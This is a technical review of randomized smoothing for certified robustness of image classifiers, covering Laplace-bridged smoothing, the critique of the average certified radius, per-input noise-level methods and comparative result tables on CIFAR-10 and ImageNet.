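On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0, with no noise training. Certification took 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, certification with a smaller network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

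These numbers are not certificates for the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower bound on p_A for the actual network, but the samples in step 4 come from the approximation, so the confidence bound covers only sampling error. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of step 3 for class scores that vary little, but they do not bound the error of step 2, which assumes small noise. At σ = 0.5, noisy copies lie far outside the region where a straight-line approximation around the clean image is reliable.

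The approximation's error is large, judging by the paper's own baseline. When the votes of a ResNet-110 trained without noise were sampled, certified accuracy at radius 0 was 8.4%. For a network trained the same way, the approximation gave 85.4% at the same noise level. So for about 77% of the images, the approximation predicted a majority for the true class that the sampled votes did not confirm.

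The radii from Laplace-bridged smoothing also do not provide a guarantee for the unsmoothed network. The proof requires the frequencies at two nearby images to be averages of one fixed function, but the method makes a new approximation at each input. Laplace-bridged smoothing has a reported certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5, while Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often have almost no accuracy under attacks of that size.

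Noise training lowered the scores of Laplace-bridged smoothing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a poorer fit of the approximation. With real votes, however, noise training raised clean accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% in their experiments. The results for Laplace-bridged smoothing are therefore not evidence that a smoothed classifier can work without noise training.

### Costs of the different approaches

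The table compares computing times on ImageNet. Lei and colleagues measured the first, second and fourth. The figure for Gaussian training is a tenth of their time for 100,000 copies.

| Approach | Training | Time per image, 10,000 copies | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training, ResNet-50 | 90 passes per noise level | 8 s | None |
| Diffusion denoising, classifier unchanged | None if both networks already exist | 232 s | Extra images for the classifier |
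| Diffusion denoising, classifier fine-tuned | Fine-tuning on denoised images | Similar for networks of the same size | Extra images for the classifier |
| rRCM, smaller | About 1,900 passes, then 150 per noise level | 6 s | None |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | Ordinary training | 10.8 s without noisy copies, but no valid certificate | None |

The figure of 1,900 passes follows from Lei and colleagues' 600,000 training steps with 4,096 images each, and every step runs the network on several versions of each image. This is a lot of computation to train a single network, but it is worthwhile if the user has many images to certify. SmoothAdv with extra images adds no computation to certification, but it needs a suitable second dataset.

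Diffusion denoising requires the least training for someone who already has a strong classifier and wants small radii, since one diffusion model serves every noise level. Certification is slow, however. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes two weeks on one graphics card.

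## The average certified radius called into question (2024–2025)

By 2024, the average certified radius (ACR) was the usual score for comparing training methods. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it for randomized smoothing. In their view, a high ACR can hide poor accuracy on hard inputs, and pursuing it has biased the design of training methods. The final version of their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

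### What a constant classifier can score

Their first theorem concerns a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class. On inputs of that class, every noisy copy gets the right answer, so p_A is 1 and only the number of copies, N, limits the certified radius. If there are K classes, the most common one makes up at least 1/K of the inputs, so

ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

The right-hand side grows without limit as N grows, so this useless classifier can reach any ACR. To exceed a value M, it is enough for N to exceed log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem holds.)

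However, the growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38 with the usual 100,000 copies per image. Reaching 0.5 would take about 24 million copies, and reaching 1.0 about 10²⁴. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the ACR at 100,000 copies is only 0.004. In practice, a constant classifier does not distort the rankings on either dataset.

In a more realistic example, Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that has a p_A of 0.9 on every input, using a balanced two-class dataset with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The table gives both classifiers' ACRs for three certification budgets. The last row extends the example to the usual budget.

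| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

With 50 copies, a unanimous vote gives a lower confidence bound on p_A of 0.87, while 45 correct votes give only 0.71. The constant classifier therefore gets a radius of 1.13 on half of the inputs, and the other classifier gets 0.544 on all of them. More copies increase both radii, but the other classifier's radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, whereas the radius for unanimous votes keeps growing, so beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always has the higher average radius.

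The two reversals depend on differences of less than 0.01, and Sun and colleagues do not show a similar reversal between trained networks. The last row is the more serious problem because, at the usual budget, a classifier that gets half of the inputs wrong has an ACR 50% higher than one that classifies every input correctly and certifies each at a radius above 1.2.

### Why easy inputs dominate the average

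At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The radius stays at zero until p_A exceeds one half, and it grows more than 1,000 times as fast as p_A when p_A is close to 1.

For a single image, the steepness of the formula reflects a real improvement. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the base classifier's errors on noisy copies by a factor of ten, and the input is safe from larger perturbations. Averaging is the problem, because a longer radius on one image can make up for a wrong answer on another. That increase on ten images adds as much to the ACR as bringing ten completely misclassified images up to 0.76. A user who needs correct answers would nearly always prefer the second change.

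Sun and colleagues add that images with a p_A below one half do not contribute to the gradient of the ACR, since a small improvement on them leaves the ACR unchanged. A training method that follows this gradient can therefore neglect them. To illustrate the harm, they describe a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognize certain difficult faces.

### What training does to hard inputs

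Sun and colleagues measured p_A for every CIFAR-10 test image after training with each method, to find out whether existing methods neglect hard inputs. The newer methods give more images a p_A close to 1 than Gaussian training does, but they also give more images a p_A close to 0. On ImageNet, they also generally leave more images with a p_A below one half than Gaussian training does.

They also measured the average length of the loss gradient on easy and hard images at σ = 0.5. A longer gradient changes the network's weights more, so they use it as a rough measure of how much an image affects training.

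| Training | Easy images | Hard images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 |
| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 |

Gaussian training puts more weight on hard images because their cross-entropy is larger. All the other methods shift weight toward easy images. CAT-RS does so most strongly, as expected, because it drops misclassified noisy copies. But the ratio does not predict the ACR well, since consistency regularization has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv and a higher ACR.

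Some drops in p_A don't affect the certificate. If the true class already gets only 30% of the votes, a fall to 2% does not reduce certified accuracy, although it can turn an abstention into a confident mistake. The loss in correct answers comes from images whose p_A falls below one half, and clean accuracy measures it directly. On CIFAR-10, the five earlier methods have clean accuracy 2.6 to 7.9 points below Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, 3.4 to 8.1 points below at σ = 0.5, and 5.8 to 12.0 points below at σ = 1. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS is an exception, with the same 43.6% as Gaussian training.

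The evidence that methods favor easy inputs is therefore good, but the evidence that the ACR caused this is weaker. SmoothAdv dates from 2019, before anyone used the ACR to evaluate training, and it shifts weight toward easy images about as much as SmoothMix does. Its developers wanted to raise certified accuracy at large radii, which only easy inputs can reach, and that goal alone may have produced the bias.

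### Raising the score on purpose

Sun and colleagues then tried to reach a record ACR by concentrating on easy inputs. Their method changes Gaussian training in three ways. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Train with Gaussian noise for the first 60 or 70 of 150 passes, using four noisy copies of each image.
2. Estimate p_A for each training image from 100 noisy copies, and permanently discard the images below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5.
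3. Every ten passes, estimate p_A again from 16 copies, and sample images with a large radius more often.
4. If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, search for harder noise. Move the noise a short step in the direction that raises the loss, rescale it to its original length, and repeat until the network makes a mistake or the steps run out. Train on the result.

Step 2 removed 9% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.

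The sampling weight in step 3 is

w = max(1, Φ⁻¹(p̂_A)/Φ⁻¹(0.75))

where p̂_A is a lower confidence bound on p_A with a failure probability of 0.1. Even if the network classifies all 16 copies correctly, the bound is only 0.87, so w is at most 1.64. The easiest images appear at most 1.64 times as often as the hardest remaining ones.

Step 4 lets the network learn from images that random noise almost never causes it to misclassify. Copies that the network already misclassifies stay as they are. After the search, easy and hard images have gradients of similar length.

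Sun and colleagues justify the rescaling with a short proof that two noise vectors of equal length have the same Gaussian density. The proof does not make the altered noise typical, because the search selects noise that causes errors. They also say their search covers a much larger space than CAT-RS, which limits each shift to a distance of 1. But at σ = 0.5 they take at most six steps of length 0.25, so the noise can move only about 1.5.

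The combined method reached ACRs of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Its lead is clear only at σ = 1. Over three runs, the method averaged 0.561 at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS, and 0.759 at σ = 0.5.

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues left out the reweighting to save time and used an existing Gaussian-trained network to choose which images to discard. Their ACRs were 0.529, 0.842 and 1.042, compared with 0.532, 0.846 and 1.071 for the best earlier method at each noise level. By their calculation, they achieved 95%, 96% and 85% of the earlier methods' improvement over Gaussian training.

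### What each change contributes

The ablation tests every combination of the three changes on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the ACR, then clean accuracy in percent. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, the table uses the four-copy result from the paper's main comparison instead of the weaker baseline in the paper's ablation (ACR 0.525), which makes each change look more effective than it is.

| Changes to Gaussian training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
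|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486, 81.3 | 0.562, 68.7 | 0.534, 51.5 |
| Discard | 0.515, 81.2 | 0.627, 68.4 | 0.665, 46.8 |
| Reweight | 0.512, 81.3 | 0.662, 68.1 | 0.695, 49.9 |
| Noise search | 0.537, 76.7 | 0.701, 63.4 | 0.690, 47.3 |
| Discard and reweight | 0.523, 81.1 | 0.672, 68.5 | 0.736, 48.8 |
| Discard and noise search | 0.550, 77.4 | 0.731, 63.4 | 0.771, 47.0 |
| Reweight and noise search | 0.554, 75.0 | 0.741, 56.1 | 0.818, 39.7 |
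| All three | 0.564, 76.6 | 0.760, 59.3 | 0.844, 42.0 |

All three changes raise the ACR, alone or together. Sun and colleagues say they mostly do so by trading accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones, but at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 only the noise search does this. At σ = 0.5, discarding and reweighting together lower clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and raise certified accuracy at every radius above 0, for example from 45.7% to 51.0% at radius 0.5 and from 23.7% to 32.4% at radius 1.0.

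Adding the discarding step to the other two changes even raises clean accuracy, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, probably because most images with a p_A below 0.4 after 60 or 70 passes are ones the network would never learn under that much noise. Training on them uses capacity but corrects few wrong answers. At σ = 0.5, however, discarding after 50 passes instead of 70 lowered certified accuracy at every radius, because the network had not yet learned some images that would have become easy.

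Ignoring hard training images thus does not necessarily make a classifier worse on hard test images. This complicates the argument against the ACR, because two of the three changes intended to exploit its weakness improved the classifier at almost every radius.

The same is true of a milder version of the full method. At σ = 0.5, using two search steps instead of six gave a clean accuracy of 66.2% and an ACR of 0.719. At every radius listed, including 0, that network has higher certified accuracy than the SmoothAdv and MACER networks in the paper's main comparison.

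### All methods under one protocol

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 is useful regardless of one's view of the ACR. Sun and colleagues certified ResNet-110 networks with the standard procedure, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used the original researchers' networks where available and retrained the others. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with the highest value for each noise level in bold. A dash marks a radius beyond the sampling limit.

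| σ | Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | **81.3** | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | – | – | – | 0.486 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | – | – | – | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | – | – | – | 0.544 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | – | – | – | 0.547 |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | – | – | – | 0.543 |
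| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | – | – | – | 0.562 |
| 0.25 | All three changes | 76.6 | **69.1** | **59.3** | **48.3** | – | – | – | **0.564** |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | **68.7** | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | – | 0.562 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 19.2 | – | 0.680 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 65.3 | **57.8** | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | – | 0.684 |
| 0.50 | Consistency | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 35.9 | 22.6 | – | 0.716 |
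| 0.50 | SmoothMix | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | – | 0.738 |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 56.8 | **50.5** | **44.6** | 38.5 | 27.1 | – | 0.757 |
| 0.50 | All three changes | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 44.4 | **38.9** | **29.0** | – | **0.760** |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | **51.5** | **44.1** | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 0.534 |
| 1.00 | MACER | 39.5 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 0.760 |
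| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 43.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 0.790 |
| 1.00 | Consistency | 45.7 | 42.0 | **37.8** | 33.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 0.757 |
| 1.00 | SmoothMix | 42.4 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 0.788 |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | **34.3** | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 0.815 |
| 1.00 | All three changes | 42.0 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 33.9 | **31.1** | **25.6** | **20.6** | **0.844** |

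Gaussian training has the highest clean accuracy at each noise level and the lowest certified accuracy at large radii. Its certified accuracy is already below that of every other method at radius 0.5 for the two lower noise levels, and at radius 0.75 for σ = 1.

The other six methods differ little at medium radii. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, all six lie between 49.3% and 50.5%. CAT-RS is the most consistent. At each noise level, it ranks first or second among the seven methods at every radius from 0.5 up to 2.0 or the largest radius that sampling can certify, whichever is smaller. Its clean accuracy is one to three percentage points higher than the combined method's at the two higher noise levels.

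### Why published scores disagree

Several ACRs in this comparison differ from those first published, so the table lists the first published value and then the value from Sun and colleagues. The first published values for Gaussian training and SmoothAdv come from Zhai and colleagues, since the original papers did not report an ACR.

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.416, 0.486 | 0.491, 0.562 | 0.458, 0.534 |
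| SmoothAdv | 0.538, 0.544 | 0.709, 0.684 | 0.787, 0.790 |
| MACER | 0.556, 0.529 | 0.726, 0.680 | 0.792, 0.760 |
| Consistency | 0.552, 0.547 | 0.720, 0.716 | 0.756, 0.757 |
| CAT-RS | 0.562, 0.562 | 0.757, 0.757 | 0.815, 0.815 |

The choice of test images explains most of the drop for MACER at σ = 0.25. Jeong and Shin had already measured 0.531 on the full test set. The remaining differences, such as 0.691 against 0.680 at σ = 0.5, are too large to be sampling noise in certification and probably come from retraining. They are enough to change a ranking, since MACER was ahead of SmoothAdv at all three noise levels in the original comparison and is behind at all three here.

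For Gaussian training, the main difference is that Sun and colleagues used four noisy copies of each image per update, as CAT-RS does, instead of one. On the full test set at σ = 0.25, the one-copy network had an ACR of 0.424 and 76.6% clean accuracy, compared with 0.486 and 81.3% for four copies. The ACR of CAT-RS is 0.138 higher than that of the one-copy network but only 0.076 higher than that of the four-copy network, so the extra copies account for almost half of its apparent advantage. At σ = 0.5, they account for about a sixth, and at σ = 1 for none.

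The stronger baseline also makes the harm to hard inputs look larger. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS has 0.3 points lower clean accuracy than the one-copy network, while the accuracy of MACER and SmoothMix is higher. All three are at least 2.6 points below the four-copy network. The four-copy network is the fairer comparison for methods that also use several copies, but part of the apparent harm to hard inputs is a gain from extra copies that these methods fail to keep.

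SmoothAdv's score depends on which SmoothAdv-trained network is used. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues list one with an ACR of 0.684 and 65.3% clean accuracy, while Jeong and Shin selected one with an ACR of 0.717 but only 53.1% clean accuracy. SmoothAdv looks weaker by ACR with the first network and worse on hard inputs with the second.

### How much of the criticism holds

The best argument for the ACR is its clear meaning. It is the area under the certified-accuracy curve, so dividing it by the largest radius that sampling can certify gives the average certified accuracy over all radii up to that limit. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.9, and an ACR of 0.757 means an average certified accuracy of 40%. This average is the right measure for a user who considers every attack size up to 1.9 equally likely. With σ, N and the test images fixed, the ACR is also convenient for comparing settings of a single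 method.

Few users are in that position, and the equal weighting strongly affects the comparison. Up to radius 1.0, the area under the curve at σ = 0.5 is about 0.46 for Gaussian training and between 0.49 and 0.51 for the other six methods. CAT-RS is slightly ahead with 0.506, and the combined method, which has the highest ACR, gets 0.495. Almost all the difference in ACR between these six therefore comes from radii above 1.0, where none certifies more than 39% of the images.

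Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 and σ = 0.5 has roughly tripled since Gaussian training. They are right that a higher ACR does not show that a classifier is better for a given user, and that a paper reporting only ACR leaves out the loss of clean accuracy that often comes with it. But their call to abandon ACR altogether goes further than their evidence, because their own attempt to exploit it led to a competitive training method.

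### Two alternative measures

Their first proposal is to report, for each radius, the best certified accuracy that a method reaches at any noise level. This suits a user who chooses the radius first and then looks for the best classifier. Applying it to their CIFAR-10 results gives the following table, in percent.

| Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
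| Gaussian | **81.3** | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 18.6 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 32.7 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
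| All three changes | 76.6 | **69.1** | **59.3** | **48.3** | **38.9** | **34.1** | **29.0** | **20.6** |

The method designed to exploit the ACR is the best at every radius above 0, and CAT-RS is second from radius 0.5 on, so the new score ranks the leading methods almost exactly as the ACR does. It also fails to show the harm to hard inputs, though for a different reason than the ACR. The values at small radii come from networks with σ = 0.25, where that harm is smallest, and the values at large radii come from other networks whose clean accuracy is not shown. Giving each network's clean accuracy beside its certified accuracy would fix this.

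The second proposal is to publish the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with a large N. For every p between 0.5 and 1, it gives the fraction of images whose true class gets at least a share p of the votes. Sun and colleagues propose calling one method better than another only if its fraction is higher at every such p. Many pairs of methods can't be ranked under this rule. Across the three noise levels, they list seven pairs with a clear winner, such as CAT-RS over SmoothMix at σ = 0.5. No method beats Gaussian training, because it has the highest fraction for p between 0.5 and about 0.65.

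The distribution also lets a user predict certified accuracy at another budget without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 noisy copies with α = 0.01, and the user wants a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1. Certification then needs a p_A of about 0.81. The combined method's expected certified accuracy is therefore 31.6%, the share of images that reach this value. It was 36.5% with 100,000 copies, so using a thousandth of the computation lowers certified accuracy by only about five points.

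Certified accuracy can also be converted back into the distribution of p_A. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS certifies 50.5% of the images at radius 0.5, which requires a p_A of about 0.84, so about 50.5% of the images have at least that p_A. For a single noise level, the distribution of p_A above one half therefore contains the same information as the full certified-accuracy curve. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* expresses the ACR as the certified radius averaged over the distribution of p_A, and uses this to estimate how much the ACR falls with fewer noisy copies.

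### What later papers report

Papers since 2025 mostly report certified accuracy at separate radii, but this is weak evidence that the critique influenced them, because Cohen and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues had already done so. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, from March 2025, reports the best value across noise levels on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and separate values for each noise level on CIFAR-10. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which shares three authors with the critique, compares methods by certified accuracy at each radius. Its specialist for large radii is the critique's σ = 1 network, which it describes as the state of the art at those radii.

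The ACR is still in use. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (September 2025) claims a record ACR on MNIST and treats the score as a measure of overall robustness. But its main tables give the best certified accuracy at each radius, next to the clean accuracy of the classifier that achieved it.

Choosing the best noise level for each radius can overstate certified accuracy when the test set is small. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) applies the approach to predicting how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, and counts a prediction within 10 degrees as correct. It measures certified accuracy on 100 test images and picks the σ with the highest value at each radius. If the same images are used both to choose σ and to report the accuracy, the result will tend to be too high.

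The median certified radius also depends on the sampling budget. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports it alongside certified accuracy at two fixed radii, using 200 noisy copies per input. On one dataset, the median is 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. These are the largest radii that 200 copies can certify at α = 0.001, so the median there reflects the noise level and the budget, and cannot distinguish between good classifiers.

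## Choosing a noise level for each input (2020–2026)

No single noise level σ gives the best certified accuracy at both small and large radii, and the best σ differs between images. A small σ needlessly limits the certified radius of an image far from the decision boundary, because the classifier still predicts the same class under heavy noise, which may change its prediction for an image near the boundary. Several methods therefore choose σ for each input, which works only if the certificate remains valid.

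### Searching for the best σ

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, use the soft radius from MACER, but they keep the network fixed and adjust σ. For each image, the search runs as follows:

1. Start from the σ used in training.
2. Draw a noise vector from N(0, I), multiply it by σ and add it to the image.
3. Compute the soft radius from the network's softmax output, and move σ a small step in the direction that increases it.
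4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times, then certify the image at the final σ with the standard procedure.

Multiplying a standard noise vector by σ makes the noisy image a differentiable function of σ, which gives a less variable gradient estimate. The search produced a σ of 0.368 for an image with a default of 0.5, and 0.423 for another with a default of 0.25.

Training uses the same search. Before each weight update, the program adjusts σ for every image in the batch, starting from that image's value in the previous pass through the data. It then applies Gaussian training, SmoothAdv or MACER with those values. For Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues used a fixed σ for 50 passes, then took one search step per image in each of the remaining 150 passes.

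*Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing* (2021) has a similar two-phase design. According to Súkeník and colleagues, the second phase finds a roughly optimal σ for each training image and adds noise at that level. *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization* reduces the computation needed to search for σ at certification by using the shape of the radius as a function of σ. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* instead trains a selector to choose the noise level.

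### Why the usual certificate fails

Cohen and colleagues' theorem compares the votes at an input with the votes at a shifted input under the same noise. If the search chooses a different σ at the shifted input, the theorem does not cover the prediction there.

Súkeník and colleagues show this with two points in a plane. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), raising σ keeps increasing the radius that the formula gives, because almost every noisy sample is assigned class 0 at any noise level. At σ = 20, for example, that radius is about 77, which is large enough to reach the origin.

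With σ = 20 at both points, this certificate is correct. Nearly all noisy copies of the origin land outside the small circle, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there too. But a search that starts from σ = 0.25 at the origin makes σ smaller, and more than 99.9% of the copies then stay inside the circle. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at the origin, where the certificate for (50, 0) was supposed to guarantee class 0.

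Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a memory that stores every processed input with its prediction and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball, it gets that ball's prediction, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one. If the input lies outside the stored balls but its ball overlaps one of another class, the new ball shrinks until the two no longer overlap. The pretrain-to-finetune method also stores regions, each with its own constant σ.

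The memory prevents contradictions within one session, but it makes predictions depend on the order of the inputs. An attacker could exploit that order, and two phones running the same classifier would have to synchronize their memories to give the same guarantee.

Súkeník and colleagues raise the more damaging objection that a memory makes the radius formula unnecessary, since any rule that assigns non-overlapping balls would be equally valid. One could smooth with a tiny σ and give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5. The 10,000 images are so far apart that the balls would probably never overlap, and the method would beat every published result. Alfarra and colleagues found no overlaps between differently classified images in their experiments, but by this argument that is not evidence that the radii are meaningful.

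Their reported gains need to be read with this in mind. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at each radius, in percent.

| Training | σ chosen per image | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Never | 79.9 | 58.3 | 40.1 | 20.2 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian | At certification | 77.2 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 27.6 | 8.0 |
| Gaussian | In training and at certification | 79.8 | 66.5 | 50.4 | 29.1 | 8.8 |
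| MACER | Never | 78.8 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 26.6 | 13.0 |
| MACER | At certification | 79.5 | 66.7 | 52.3 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| MACER | In training and at certification | 82.4 | 68.3 | 52.7 | 31.7 | 13.8 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing σ at certification, where the validity problem arises. Training with a separate noise level for each input adds 2.6 points at radius 0.5 for Gaussian training and 0.4 for MACER. The baselines are also weak, because these networks have only 18 layers. The 110-layer MACER network that Sun and colleagues later certified at a fixed σ reached 55.9% at radius 0.5, more than any result in the table.

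### How slowly σ may vary

Súkeník and colleagues also found that, in high dimensions, σ can hardly change between nearby points if a certificate must follow from p_A and the two noise levels alone.

The reason is again the length of the noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. With σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9. Suppose an input has σ = 0.5 and a point very close to it has σ = 0.45. Suppose also that the base classifier returns class B within distance 26 of the input and class A farther away. Fewer than one in a million noisy copies of the input get class B, so its p_A is almost 1. But nearly all noisy copies of the neighboring point get class B.

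The worst-case base classifier has a flat boundary when σ is constant and a spherical one when σ varies. The table gives the lowest ratio of the neighbor's σ to the input's σ at which certification could still be possible.

| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

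For a CIFAR-10 image with a p_A of 0.999, a radius of 1 cannot be certified if σ falls by more than 5% anywhere within distance 1 of the image. This limit applies even at distance zero, so points farther from the image need noise levels still closer to the image's own.

Súkeník and colleagues built a valid method within these limits. Their σ changes by at most about 1% or 2% per unit of distance, and it grows with an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images. They assume that isolated images tend to lie farther from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, certified accuracy was higher than with a constant σ at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because it dropped less abruptly at the largest radii, but it was generally lower at 0.5. Clean accuracy and the imbalance between classes did not change significantly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust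 Training and Certification* (2022) also reports no notable improvement over constant noise.

The rule for choosing σ may partly explain the limited results. On artificial data where distance to the neighbors predicted distance from the boundary well, the method raised both clean accuracy and certified radii. Pixel distances between photographs predict it less well. Numerical problems also kept the method from running on ImageNet.

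### Choosing between a robust and an accurate network

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACES, which combines a smoothed classifier with an ordinary one and chooses between them for each input. This amounts to allowing two noise levels, σ and zero. Müller and colleagues introduced this compositional architecture in 2021 with non-random certificates, which are hard to compute for large networks, and ACES adapted it to randomized smoothing.

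The choice depends on the entropy of the robust network's softmax output, which is low when the network is confident. Each noisy copy of the input votes for the robust network if the entropy is at most a threshold θ, and for the accurate network otherwise. Because the choice is a majority vote under noise, it has its own certified radius. If the robust network is chosen, the final radius is the smaller of the radii for the choice and the class. Inputs that go to the accurate network get a prediction without a certificate.

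The table shows the trade-off on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. The robust network is a ResNet-50 with consistency regularization, and the accurate one is an EfficientNet-B7. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

| θ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 43.6% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
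| 0.3 | 68.8% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 (robust network only) | 57.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points, and 28.2% of the images are then certified at radius 1.0. A user can change θ without retraining, and the accurate network adds little computation because it runs only once per input.

The high clean accuracy does not extend to inputs under attack. At θ = 0.1, certified accuracy falls from 80.0% at radius 0 to 33.6% at radius 0.25, because ACES sends more than half of the images to an ordinary network, whose predictions a tiny perturbation may change. ACES does not enlarge any image's certified radius, but it suits a user who mostly expects unaltered images and wants a certificate whenever one is available.

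### Keeping σ constant inside the certified ball

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Dual RS), which Chenhao Sun, Yuhao Mao and Martin Vechev published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, allows large differences in σ between images but none within a certified ball. Suppose σ is constant within distance R_σ of an input, and the usual formula at that σ gives a radius of R_c. The prediction then cannot change within

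R = min(R_σ, R_c)

The proof uses the fact that, inside the ball where σ is constant, the classifier with varying noise is identical to one with fixed noise. The ordinary certificate therefore applies, whatever values σ takes outside the ball. The limits found by Súkeník and colleagues don't apply because they concern pairs of points with different noise levels, and the ball contains no such pair. The current version of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* comes with computer-checked proofs.

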